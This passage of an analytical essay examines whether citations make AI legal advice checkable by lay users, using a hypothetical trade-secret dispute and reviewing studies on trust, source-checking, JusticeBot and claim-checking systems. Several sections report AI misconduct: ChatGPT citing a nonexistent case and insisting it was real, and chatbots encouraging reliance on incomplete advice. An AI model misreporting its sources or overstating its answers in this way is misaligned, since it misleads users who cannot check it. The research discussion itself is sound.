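Under case B, the manufacturer must lose. She has both of the weaknesses that defeated the plaintiff in that case, and she lacks one of that plaintiff's strengths. Even if she proved that the locked drawer counted as a security measure, her case would be only as strong as that plaintiff's.

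The system cited only case A, which exists, supports the claim attached to it, remains good law and matches the account the user gave. But the advice was wrong on her actual facts. She probably wouldn't have found the error by reading the whole case, because nobody in it argued about reverse engineering and the judge had no reason to discuss it.

The missing fact and the missing case also made each other harder to find. Without F16, her account resembles case B less closely, so search software is less likely to retrieve the case. And unless she sees case B, she has little reason to mention F16.

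### The missing opponent

In court, the buyer would have good reason to look for both omissions. His lawyer could ask an engineer to take the manufacturer's product apart and would search for cases like case B. Santosh and colleagues describe legal argument as a competition where each side builds a theory of the case for an arbitrator and tries to address the weaknesses its opponent will raise. *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* also treats the need to respond to both parties' arguments as a specific feature of legal decisions.

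A judge may also find case B without help from either side. American professional rules generally require a lawyer to tell the court about binding authority against her client if she knows of it and the other side has not cited it. So when a judge relies on case A after a contested hearing, the other side has had a chance to attack it and cite a better case. The system's citation of case A looks the same to the manufacturer, but nobody has argued against it.

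Courts don't always work this way. They sometimes overlook binding cases, and a defendant may fail to appear or have no lawyer. A lawyer giving private advice may be a fairer comparison for the system, since the buyer takes no part in that either. But a competent trade-secret lawyer would ask about reverse engineering because she knows plaintiffs can lose on it. She would also look for case B because she would expect the other side to cite it, and her client might be able to sue her for negligence if she didn't look. The manufacturer will face an opponent eventually, but by then she may already have paid to file a claim she can't win.

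### Showing the user the other side

A system could search for the best opposing cases itself, as HYPO did with its counterexamples. The search can also reveal missing facts. On the manufacturer's original account, only the absence of F16 keeps case B from forcing a loss. A program could look for precedents that are one factor away from changing the answer and ask about that factor: "Could a competitor learn your design by taking the product apart?" If the manufacturer said yes, the program would have found both the missing fact and the missing case. Such systems can also include language models. *Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses teams of AI agents to build arguments that users can contest.

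The manufacturer would still have to trust that the system had found the strongest opposing case. She can read any case it shows her, but she can't tell from those cases whether a more damaging one exists. Search software often fails to put the best case first. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) tested search models on a collection built from 64,284 British judgments and concluded that ranking the most relevant paragraph of a precedent first remains an open problem.

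A system can also lose a case before its main search begins. Boven and colleagues used a language model to label judgments by the legal questions they decided, and then searched only those with the right label. In a check of 100 judgments, their chosen model found 94% of the relevant rulings, compared with 88% for GPT-5.4. They preferred it even though it marked more irrelevant rulings as relevant, because missing a relevant case is worse than reading an irrelevant one. The system can recover a missed judgment if it retrieves another decision in the same litigation. Otherwise, if case B were among the missed 6%, a user who asked the system for opposing cases would not see it.

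Asking for opposing cases could also mislead her into underestimating her claim. The models in the three-ply experiments often produced arguments even when the precedents gave no basis for them. A model told to find an opposing case might likewise cite one that a lawyer would quickly dismiss, and she might drop a good claim because of it.

Even if the system showed her case B, she would have to answer its question about reverse engineering correctly. Suppose a skilled engineer could copy the design, but only after six months in a laboratory. She would have to make another legal judgment about whether that counts as F16, or leave that judgment to the system.

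## What lay people do with cited sources

Premise 5 is that the user can carry out the checks and does so. If the manufacturer never opens case A, the citation can't protect her from bad advice, and if she opens it and misreads it, she may trust that advice more. Several experiments have tested how people treat AI answers that come with sources, mostly using general-knowledge questions. Some measured whether people trusted the answer, and others measured whether they checked it or ended up with the right one. A result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others.

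### When an explanation helps someone decide

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the system's answer. The paper counts a decision as improved only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. If a system reports only that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A quick check like this makes even a poor adviser useful. Suppose she can solve half of a set of problems alone, the system solves 10%, and she always recognises a correct solution. She can accept the system's correct answers and solve half of the rest herself, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

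If the drawn line crosses a wall, the drawing is wrong, but the maze may still have another route. A drawing of one route hardly helps if the question is which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that the system would have to draw the shortest route to each exit. The manufacturer's question is similar, because case A shows one way a plaintiff has won, and the manufacturer also needs to know about cases like case B, which support the opposite conclusion.

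Most explanations in earlier experiments pointed to the words or features that influenced the system. In one of Fok and Weld's illustrations, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss the mistake. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer.

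Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 of those showed no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, which they acknowledge is a matter of degree, and knowing how each experiment turned out could have influenced their borderline decisions.

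The main objection is that an explanation seems deceptive if it isn't faithful to how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a system is good at. But for a single decision, they reply, an unfaithful explanation that lets someone check the answer is more useful than a faithful one that doesn't. For example, a list of a large model's weights would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help anyone check its answer. This reply works well for a maze, but it is less convincing for a legal dispute that lasts months, in which the manufacturer will return to the system with new facts.

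Verification also depends on what the person already knows. Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos into when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. One condition is that members who couldn't solve the problem know enough to recognise the solution. Everyone knows that a route through a maze can't cross a wall, but few people without legal training know that a judge's side remark can't bind a later court. Some questions also have no demonstrably correct answer. A user can settle whether case A exists, but whether a locked drawer was an adequate precaution is partly a matter of judgment.

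### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and each came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The software found the citations by searching the web after ChatGPT had finished, so none could have been the source of the answer. For some participants, it substituted links from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about house prices.

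Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant but small, and trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, citations added 0.39 points of trust, but random ones added 0.27 less, a net gain of about 0.13 over no citations. They don't report a significance test for that gain. Their one direct comparison covers only the random citations that participants checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly lower than in answers with no citations. It is safer to conclude that citations raised trust overall and that random ones raised it less, if at all.

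Participants checked citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. This figure is generous, because a check meant hovering the mouse over the citation number to display the web address, which someone could do without reading the source. Participants were more likely to check at least once when they had five citations (59 of 101) than when they had one (24 of 96).

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The experiment can't establish whether they checked because they were already suspicious or became suspicious after seeing the address. More worryingly, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. If the manufacturer found that one of the system's citations was irrelevant to her question, she would have good reason to doubt the others.

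These participants had little reason to check, since they were paid two dollars, chose their own questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the participants' trust was justified.

### Sources and right answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured accuracy in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. A response could include a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. The researchers registered their analysis plan before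 collecting the data.

The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong responses, which participants saw equally often.

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who accepted a right answer | Participants who accepted a wrong answer | Participants' accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
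| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase for right answers was not significant by itself. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

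This is the best evidence that citations can help people judge an answer, but the benefit was modest. More than two thirds of participants still accepted wrong answers that came with sources. The bottom row is closest to what a legal chatbot provides, which is usually an explanation with citations attached. In that format, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

The exact percentages depend on the questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. That is why people who saw no explanation or sources accepted wrong answers more often. The differences between rows are more likely to hold elsewhere than the percentages are.

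Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their final answers was 4.92 with nothing attached, 5.43 with sources, and 5.61 with sources and an explanation.

### Who clicked, and what it did for them

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Another 33 clicked on one for just one of the four questions that came with sources, 18 for two, 23 for three and 45 for all four. This means people clicked about 26% of the times they could. They clicked about equally often for right and wrong answers. They clicked slightly less often when Theta also gave an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

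Clicking went with better results, especially when Theta was wrong.

| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources provided, none clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources provided, at least one clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who clicked were right 60.1% of the time overall, while Theta was right in about 52% of those cases. This fits Fok and Weld's view, because the sources let people catch some of Theta's mistakes. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful or better informed, so the table can't show how much accuracy would rise if everyone clicked.

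People who clicked on a cited web page still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though conditions were unusually favourable, with pages that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for people who didn't click. Zhao and colleagues' legally trained checkers needed far longer for each question.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The questions covered general facts, mathematics, and health or law, including whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants checked sources in 30 instances, and in many of these ChatGPT was right. In the 11 known to involve a wrong answer from ChatGPT, participants gave the right answer seven times and repeated ChatGPT's wrong answer four times. Eleven checks are far too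 few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that people can open a source and still miss the error.

The participants who thought aloud clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger experiment. They knew that a researcher was watching, and the researcher had suggested that they ask ChatGPT for sources. The rate of checking depends on the setting, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how often people with legal problems would check.

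Some participants also took the sources as evidence of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. One said a citation implied that the information "came from this source". The experiments on post-rationalization show that this inference can be wrong, and people who wrongly make it may feel less need to look up the law themselves.

### When accepting the answer is reasonable

A person who can't check an answer may still have good reason to accept it. Fok and Weld consider it reasonable to rely on a system when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone, even if it turns out to be wrong this time. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have been right about 71% of the time with sources alone and 77% with sources and an explanation, compared with 95% if they had accepted every answer.

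A user who follows this policy consistently doesn't need citations, because she relies on the system's record instead of checking its reasons. But she does need to know that record. The manufacturer doesn't know how often the system is right about trade secrets in her state, and even a good average would not protect her if her dispute were unusual.

### Trust in AI legal advice

Many people say they would trust a language model on legal matters. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025, asking each about trust for two of six topics. Of those asked about legal matters, 69.0% trusted information from language models at least somewhat, and 18.7% trusted it very much. They trusted legal experts, online search, and friends and family more than language models. These figures may overstate trust among the general public, because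 respondents came from an online research platform and probably use language models more than most people, and regular users were much more likely to trust them.

Enock and Margetts suggest that people may prefer a source they trust enough and can reach easily over the one they trust most. A chatbot, unlike a trade-secret lawyer, is free and available at midnight.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared people's reactions to legal advice from ChatGPT and from British lawyers. In their first experiment, 100 people in the UK read advice on 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it. When participants did not know the source, ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. When participants knew the source, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, not a significant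 difference. In a second experiment, 78 people who were not told the source also preferred ChatGPT's advice, by 7.08 to 6.82. In a third, 110 people distinguished the two kinds of advice better than chance.

People preferred the language model's advice only when they didn't know where it came from, and only slightly. Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act and didn't ask participants to judge whether the advice was correct. Their examples suggest that advice people are willing to act on can be quite wrong. In one example, a user asks about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeats this name and explains what the law supposedly prohibits. The lawyer works out that the ticket probably refers to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explains a different offence.

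In another example, a landlord threatens to evict a tenant over a dog after promising that dogs were allowed. ChatGPT's answer mentions two statutes, says that the landlord must act reasonably and recommends a housing charity. The lawyer cites a Supreme Court decision on clauses that allow a contract to be changed only in writing, and says that the tenant's argument may fail if the lease has one. This gives the tenant a precedent to look up and a clause to check for in the lease. The lawyer's answer is also harder to read, which may have made some participants less willing to act on it. The experiment didn't vary citations separately, so it can't show whether the precedent helped or hurt.

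### Checking by people with real legal problems

People with a real dispute have more reason to check cited sources than participants in an experiment do. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026, in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. About three quarters had used it to draft documents such as demand letters and court filings.

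In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer described verifying the AI's output independently. This includes checking legal sources, asking a professional, and comparing the answers of several models. Fifteen people described comparing models, which may be more than half of this group. Comparing models is a weak check on a precedent, because two models can make the same mistake and users can compare them without opening the case.

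Separately, 30 people asked a Reddit forum about the AI's advice while they could still act on the replies. How much this helped probably depended on the forum. Posts in legal forums averaged only 2.5 comments, about two thirds of which discussed the substance of the problem. Posts in technology forums averaged 38.4 comments, 11% of which were substantive.

Most accounts mention neither kind of check, but some people may have checked without saying so. Owens and colleagues therefore treat the reported rate of verification as a minimum. People who post on Reddit may also differ from those who don't, and they may prefer to post about successes. Accounts of good outcomes outnumbered those of bad ones by about 20 to 1.

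Unchecked advice can also appear to work. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. The law may have been on the user's side, or the landlord may not have wanted to argue with someone who seemed to have a lawyer. Either way, the user wouldn't have learned whether the letter was correct. An opponent with a lawyer is harder to bluff, and people reported good outcomes in 26% of disputes against such opponents, compared with 50% against individuals without a lawyer. Those figures come from 31 and 18 accounts, and disputes in which people hire lawyers are probably harder to win anyway.

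### Highlighted text and similar examples

These studies cover trust, willingness to act and checking, but not whether an explanation helped anyone reach a better legal decision. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) tested this for a different kind of explanation, highlighted text. It used disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark owner tries to take a name from whoever registered it. One system predicted the outcome and highlighted the passages it had weighted most heavily. In a test with 61 people, the highlighting did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. A test this size could have missed a small benefit, but the result agrees with what Fok and Weld report about highlighting in other fields. The effect might also differ between users. Branting (2020) distinguishes the tasks of people who represent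 themselves from those of the officials who decide their claims, and an official who decides hundreds of similar disputes would know much better what to do with a highlighted passage.

Cited cases are explanations by example, and experiments on this kind of explanation have mostly used images. Fok and Weld list two such experiments. In one, people classified images with the help of the most similar images in the system's data. People and the system together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the system's answer and confidence, so the examples may have added nothing. The other experiment used prototypes (typical examples of a category) and maps of the parts of the image that influenced the system. It found no such gain, and Fok and Weld cite it among the studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust.

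People may do even worse with precedents than this mixed record suggests. Suppose a system identifies a bird in a photograph as a goldfinch and shows three other photographs of goldfinches. A person who couldn't have named the bird can see that all four have a red face and a yellow bar on the wing. She can do this because she is used to comparing things by eye and most of the information she needs is in the pictures.

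When the same person compares her dispute with case A, she doesn't know which features matter. Two judgments about stolen designs for door hinges may look alike but turn on different legal questions, while the best precedent for a dispute about machinery may be a case about a cocktail. A difference from case A may even strengthen her claim, whereas a difference between two birds only makes a match less likely. Unlike a correctly labelled photograph of a goldfinch, case A can also stop being a valid precedent, because a court can overrule it.

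Even with pictures, a person has to know which similarities count before a comparison is useful. Edible and poisonous mushrooms can look almost identical, so a beginner who compares photographs may be confident and badly wrong. Fok and Weld mention scans for prostate cancer, where a viewer needs to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour.

Lay people can check the answers to a few legal questions partly by comparing examples. In a domain-name dispute, the trademark owner has to show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark. Most people could compare "brightleaf-shop" with the trademark "Brightleaf" and with pairs of names from earlier disputes. But the owner also has to show that the other party has no legitimate interest in the name, and that they registered and used it in bad faith, and comparing the names doesn't help with either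 of these.

### Which results carry over to precedents

Citations probably make people trust legal advice more, too. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers more when the answers had citations, although they rarely looked at the citations, and a case name with a court and a year looks at least as authoritative as a numbered link. The size of the effect could easily differ for legal advice, because people may be more suspicious when money is at stake or may have heard about invented cases.

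How often people would check is much harder to predict. A person who could lose her business has a strong reason to read the cited case, but a judgment takes far longer to read than a web page, and she may have to pay for access. The evidence from Reddit suggests that many people with real disputes don't check, or at least don't mention checking.

Kim and colleagues' finding that sources improve accuracy applies only partly to legal citations. Their web pages often stated the answer or gave the figures needed to work it out. A user can check a legal citation in much the same way if she only wants to know whether the case exists or who won. But case A does not state whether the manufacturer will win, because it concerns a different dispute. She has to reason from that case to her own, and participants in the web-page experiments did not have to do anything like this. CATO's teaching studies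 did require such reasoning, but only from future law students with hours of training.

None of these studies tested whether a cited precedent helps people without legal training tell sound legal advice from unsound advice. An experiment could test this directly by giving lay participants a dispute and a system's advice, which lawyers had already judged to be sound or unsound. Some participants would see only the advice, others would also see a citation, and a third group would have the full judgment and time to read it. The researchers would compare how often each group accepted sound advice and rejected unsound advice. If citations made people accept both kinds more often, they would be making the advice more persuasive without helping people judge it.

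Such an experiment would also need different kinds of unsound advice, because an average could hide large differences in how often participants catch each kind. Participants might quickly catch an invented case once they searched for it, and some might notice that a court had held the opposite of what the system claimed. They would probably do much worse when the cited case was real and relevant but the system had left out a stronger one on the other side. Reading the cited case might even make them more confident in the wrong answer.

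## Systems that do part of the checking for the user

Lay users rarely open the cases a system cites, and they may misread those they do. One response is to give them less to judge. The manufacturer may never learn to identify a holding, but she could answer a plain question about her own workshop or notice a warning that a cited case doesn't support the sentence next to it.

### JusticeBot

JusticeBot is a free website for landlords and tenants in Quebec. The Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal launched it in July 2021 with the province's housing tribunal. Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) explain in *JusticeBot* that legal experts build such a tool by reading past decisions on an issue and drawing a flow chart of the questions judges answer to reach a result. In Quebec, for example, a landlord can end a lease over frequent late payment if it causes serious harm, so the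 chart has a question about frequency, followed by one about harm. The experts also add questions that judges consider but the legislation doesn't mention, such as whether the landlord in a bedbug dispute acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated.

The experts then attach real decisions to the chart. The law doesn't define "frequently late", so a landlord who reaches that question sees summaries of up to five decisions in which the judge found the tenant frequently late, and up to five in which the judge did not. In one example, seven late payments in twelve months counted as frequent, and two in three months did not. The landlord compares these with the tenant's record and answers yes or no. JusticeBot then explains the landlord's rights based on those answers and shows how similar cases ended. Some judges ended the lease, while others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each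 month. Users can also go back and change an answer to see what difference it makes.

This design does much of what premise 2 requires of the user, because a legal expert has read each decision and summarised what it says on one point. It also makes premise 3 easier to meet, since counting late payments takes no legal training. Showing decisions that went each way partly meets premise 4, although users see only the ones the experts chose. Premise 1 doesn't really hold, because the result depends on the flow chart. If someone deleted a decision, the user would see one fewer example but the same explanation of her rights.

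Users therefore have to trust that the experts drew the chart correctly and keep it up to date, and they have to trust their own answers. Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a user who misjudges a vague question may get inaccurate information. They accept this risk because earlier research had shown how hard it is to predict the outcome of a new case, and JusticeBot does not try to predict it.

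People had used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times by May 2023, and almost 90% of them came from the tribunal's own website. Of the 35 survey respondents, 63% said they had received the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89% would recommend the tool. The survey drew about one response for every 570 uses, and it measured satisfaction. To find out whether JusticeBot helps people judge their cases, researchers would have to compare users' answers with a judge's findings on the same facts.

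Coverage is a bigger problem. Over 60 days, 52% of users picked "Other" from the list of issues, because the chart didn't cover their problem or they couldn't find the right entry. The chart already had 127 questions and 146 conclusions for one area of law in one province. Building a chart that size makes sense for housing, where the tribunal receives about 64,000 claims a year, but probably not for trade secrets. Westermann and Benyekhlef also expect the method to be harder to apply in common-law fields where judges reason by analogy from earlier cases.

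*ChatGPT and JusticeBot* (Tan, March 2023), from the same laboratory, compared the two tools on three simulated housing disputes. ChatGPT handled loosely worded questions better, but it cited an Ontario case that doesn't exist and, when asked, still described it as real. JusticeBot's vetted content was more reliable, but a user with a different pest problem might not realise that the questions about bedbugs also applied to it. The test was very small, and that version of ChatGPT is long out of date.

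Tan suggested combining the two, using a language model to interpret the user's words and JusticeBot to supply the law. The laboratory has moved slowly in this direction. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *JusticeBot* page, updated in April 2026, describes a version called JusticeBot+ that accepts dictation and photographs and can find information for users who don't know the legal terms. But its *LLMediator* (2026), a set of project summaries, shows that a feature for finding the right question from plain language had been built and never added to the public site. The laboratory planned to add it in summer 2026, and to prototype a chat interface for choosing an issue and a tool that drafts new branches of the chart. The chat interface would be less risky than the drafting tool, because if it picks the wrong issue, the user still sees vetted law and may notice that it doesn't fit. A badly drafted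 branch could misstate the law to everyone who reaches it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Other systems let a language model write freely and then check what it wrote. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, built one from two copies of the same model, a Drafter and a Critic. It works in four steps:

1. Search software retrieves eight passages.
2. The Drafter writes an answer in a fixed format, with a citation to one of those passages after each claim.
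3. The Critic receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, which might persuade it to repeat a mistake.
4. The Critic splits the draft into single claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source.

The user gets the answer with the list of verdicts. The manufacturer could then look at the few claims the Critic flagged instead of reading all of case A.

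GANDR answered 70.8% of 185 legal questions correctly with only genuine citations, compared with 59.5% for the best of five other systems using the same model. A citation counted as genuine if it pointed to a retrieved passage, whether or not the passage supported the claim. Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Drafter's instructions and to a simple format check, and none of it to the Critic. GANDR releases an answer once the format is right, even if the Critic has flagged claims in it. When the researchers held answers back until 95% of the claims passed, accuracy fell to 48.1%, because rewriting made the answers worse.

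The Critic is useful only as a source of warnings, so its warnings have to be reliable. Two people with legal training marked 148 claims without seeing its verdicts, and agreed on 131. Of the claims the Critic flagged, 80% needed attention, and it flagged 88% of all the claims that did. These figures imply that it marked 35 of the 131 claims as supported, and that both people thought 11 of those were not fully supported. A user who read only the flagged claims would have missed those 11, nearly a third of the claims marked as supported. The Critic used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

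The Critic also checks only the passages it receives. In one example, the Drafter generated the claim that a contract did not address who owned the intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The Critic marked the claim as unsupported, but no single clause could have supported it, because the claim is about what the whole contract leaves out. Similarly, no single passage could support the claim that "no case points more strongly the other way". Auditing therefore helps users check whether a source supports a sentence, which is only part of premise 2. They must still trust that the search software found the right cases and that someone else checked whether those cases are still good law.

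### Declining to answer

A system could also stop when it has no suitable case. Demir compared four decision models with the six language models that had to choose a holding or "none of these". A decision model is built on a language model, but it returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows two kinds of mistake.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
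|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it declined about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Combining two models worked better. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted Gemini's choice only if pplx-decider made the same one, that rate fell to 9.4%, and the share of correct results barely changed. But 12.7% of the questions went to a person even though the right holding was available, up from 3.0%.

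If a wrong citation counts as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fall to about 2% or less. Demir assumes that this person is a lawyer, for whom an unnecessary warning means one more case to look up. The manufacturer might have to pay a lawyer or give up, and a lay user would often leave without an answer.

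Declining helps with premise 2 and can warn a user that the system has found nothing suitable, but it doesn't show that no suitable case exists. Demir's test simulated missing authority only by replacing the right holding with a similar one, so it doesn't measure whether models decline when the only available case is overruled or comes from the wrong state.

### Training that rewards support

Developers might reduce these errors during training. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, worked on reward models, which score answers so that training can steer a language model towards better ones. For each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, they prepared some sets of passages that included the one with the answer and others that left it out. Four language models wrote answers, and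 another model judged them. If the needed passage was missing, a response that declined to answer ranked above one that didn't. Otherwise, the better-supported answer ranked higher, and if support didn't separate them, the correct or more complete one did.

Ministral-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, initially picked the better of two answers 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its best score after training was 84.9%, which it reached only after the researchers rewrote some answers so that good and bad ones were about the same length. Without the rewriting, it reached 66.0%, partly because answer length distorted its scores.

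Some of the improvement carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model had answered "yes" to almost everything. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which could be chance. Two other models improved by at most 2.6 points on either test.

These results concern judging answers, and Franzone and colleagues did not test whether a language model trained this way writes better ones. Language models also supplied the judgments used for training, though experts wrote the questions and reference answers. Still, the approach rewards the behaviour users need, and if it works, answers should meet premise 2 more often. But the manufacturer would have nothing new to inspect, so she would have to trust the developer's tests.

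### Review by a lawyer

A lawyer can check premises 2 to 4 together and notice problems that no citation check would find. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury). They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. Their main concern was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts and still encouraged people to rely on the answers, not that they invented cases. Some of the immigration advice included steps that would make migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

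Forty conversations are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers based them on disputes in which help from nonlawyers had already led to a court case. But the attorneys' criticism applies to the system the manufacturer used, which never prompted her about reverse engineering. A program that checked the system's citation to case A would have found no error.

Some legal-aid services already build in this kind of review. *In With the Old* (2026) describes Law Help Interactive, a service that helps people without lawyers prepare legal documents. Its Connect feature lets a legal-aid lawyer review and edit a user's answers. Nobody appears to have published how many errors such reviewers catch, or whether their clients do better in court.

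Review takes time that legal aid is short of, and lawyers miss things too, like the two senior solicitors who let an AI-drafted letter go to court unchecked. But lawyers owe their clients duties of competence and confidentiality, and clients can sue them for negligence. It is unsettled whether anyone is accountable for a chatbot's advice in the same way. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

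When a lawyer reviews the AI's advice, the citations mainly help the lawyer. The user no longer has to check them, so premise 5 matters much less. She trusts the reviewer for the same reasons she would trust any lawyer.

### What a display could show the manufacturer

One screen could combine several of these ideas, as in the illustration below. No system produces this display, and the cases and their later history are invented.

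| Part of the display | What the manufacturer would see |
|---|---|
| Facts to confirm | You showed the buyer your design in negotiations. He had agreed not to disclose it. His product is identical to yours. |
| Facts still needed | Could a competitor work out your design by taking the product apart? How did you protect your drawings? |
| Best case found for you | Case A. The plaintiff had also disclosed her secret in negotiations. She won because of a non-disclosure agreement. |
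| Best case found for the buyer | Case B. The plaintiff had an agreement, security measures and an identical product. She lost because she had disclosed the design and others could work it out. |
| Decisive difference | In case B, others could work out the design from the product. |
| Later treatment | Case A: a court in another state declined to follow it. Case B: a higher court in your state followed it. Last searched on 1 December 2026. |

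The program could also work out what depends on her answers. If no other factors apply, the result model gives these results:

| How the law would treat her precautions | Others can't work out the design | Others can work out the design |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures (F6) | Case A forces a win | Case B forces a loss |
| Neither factor | Case A forces a win | Case B forces a loss |
| No security measures (F19) | Neither case settles it | Case B forces a loss |

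So the program should ask about reverse engineering first. If others can work out the design, she loses under case B no matter what a court would think of the locked drawer and the shared drive, so she can skip that difficult question. But before she gives up, the program should ask about strengths that the plaintiff in case B lacked. For example, if the manufacturer's design was unique (F15), case B would no longer force a loss.

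She would still have to decide whether six months in a laboratory counts as being able to work out a design. JusticeBot's method could help by showing her short summaries of decisions in which courts said yes and decisions in which they said no. A legal-aid lawyer could also review a one-page display much faster than a long conversation.

The display would support premise 1 only if fixed rules produced the result from these cases, as in HYPO. A language model could instead decide on "yes" first and then fill in the boxes, producing the same display. A stronger case than the "best case found" may also be missing from the database. The first row protects her only if she reads it. *In With the Old* raises the similar idea of asking users to confirm a drafted statement of facts, but people who seldom open a source may also click "confirm" without much thought.

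### Whether machine checking only moves the trust

A sceptic could object that the user has gained nothing, because if the manufacturer can't tell whether a system has read case A correctly, she can't tell whether the Critic has either. GANDR's Drafter and Critic are also the same model, so they may misread a case in the same way. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In Demir's experiment, pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding as Gemini for about half of Gemini's wrong citations.

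Researchers can measure how well a checker does a narrow task. Two people with legal training can usually agree on whether a passage supports a sentence, as they did for 88.5% of GANDR's claims, whereas nobody can mark "yes, you can win" as right or wrong until a court decides. Testers can also remove the right holding and count how often a model declines. With a published error rate, the manufacturer would know how often the checker was wrong in tests, which she doesn't know about most legal chatbots. Some checks, such as looking up a citation or comparing two lists of factors, don't need a language model, and anyone with access to the database can repeat them and get the same result.

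This reply is convincing for premise 2 if the tests resemble the user's problem, but so far they mostly don't. GANDR's questions came from existing benchmarks, and the two people who marked its claims were collaborators on the project. A good score on that test is weak evidence of how well GANDR would handle trade-secret law in the manufacturer's state.

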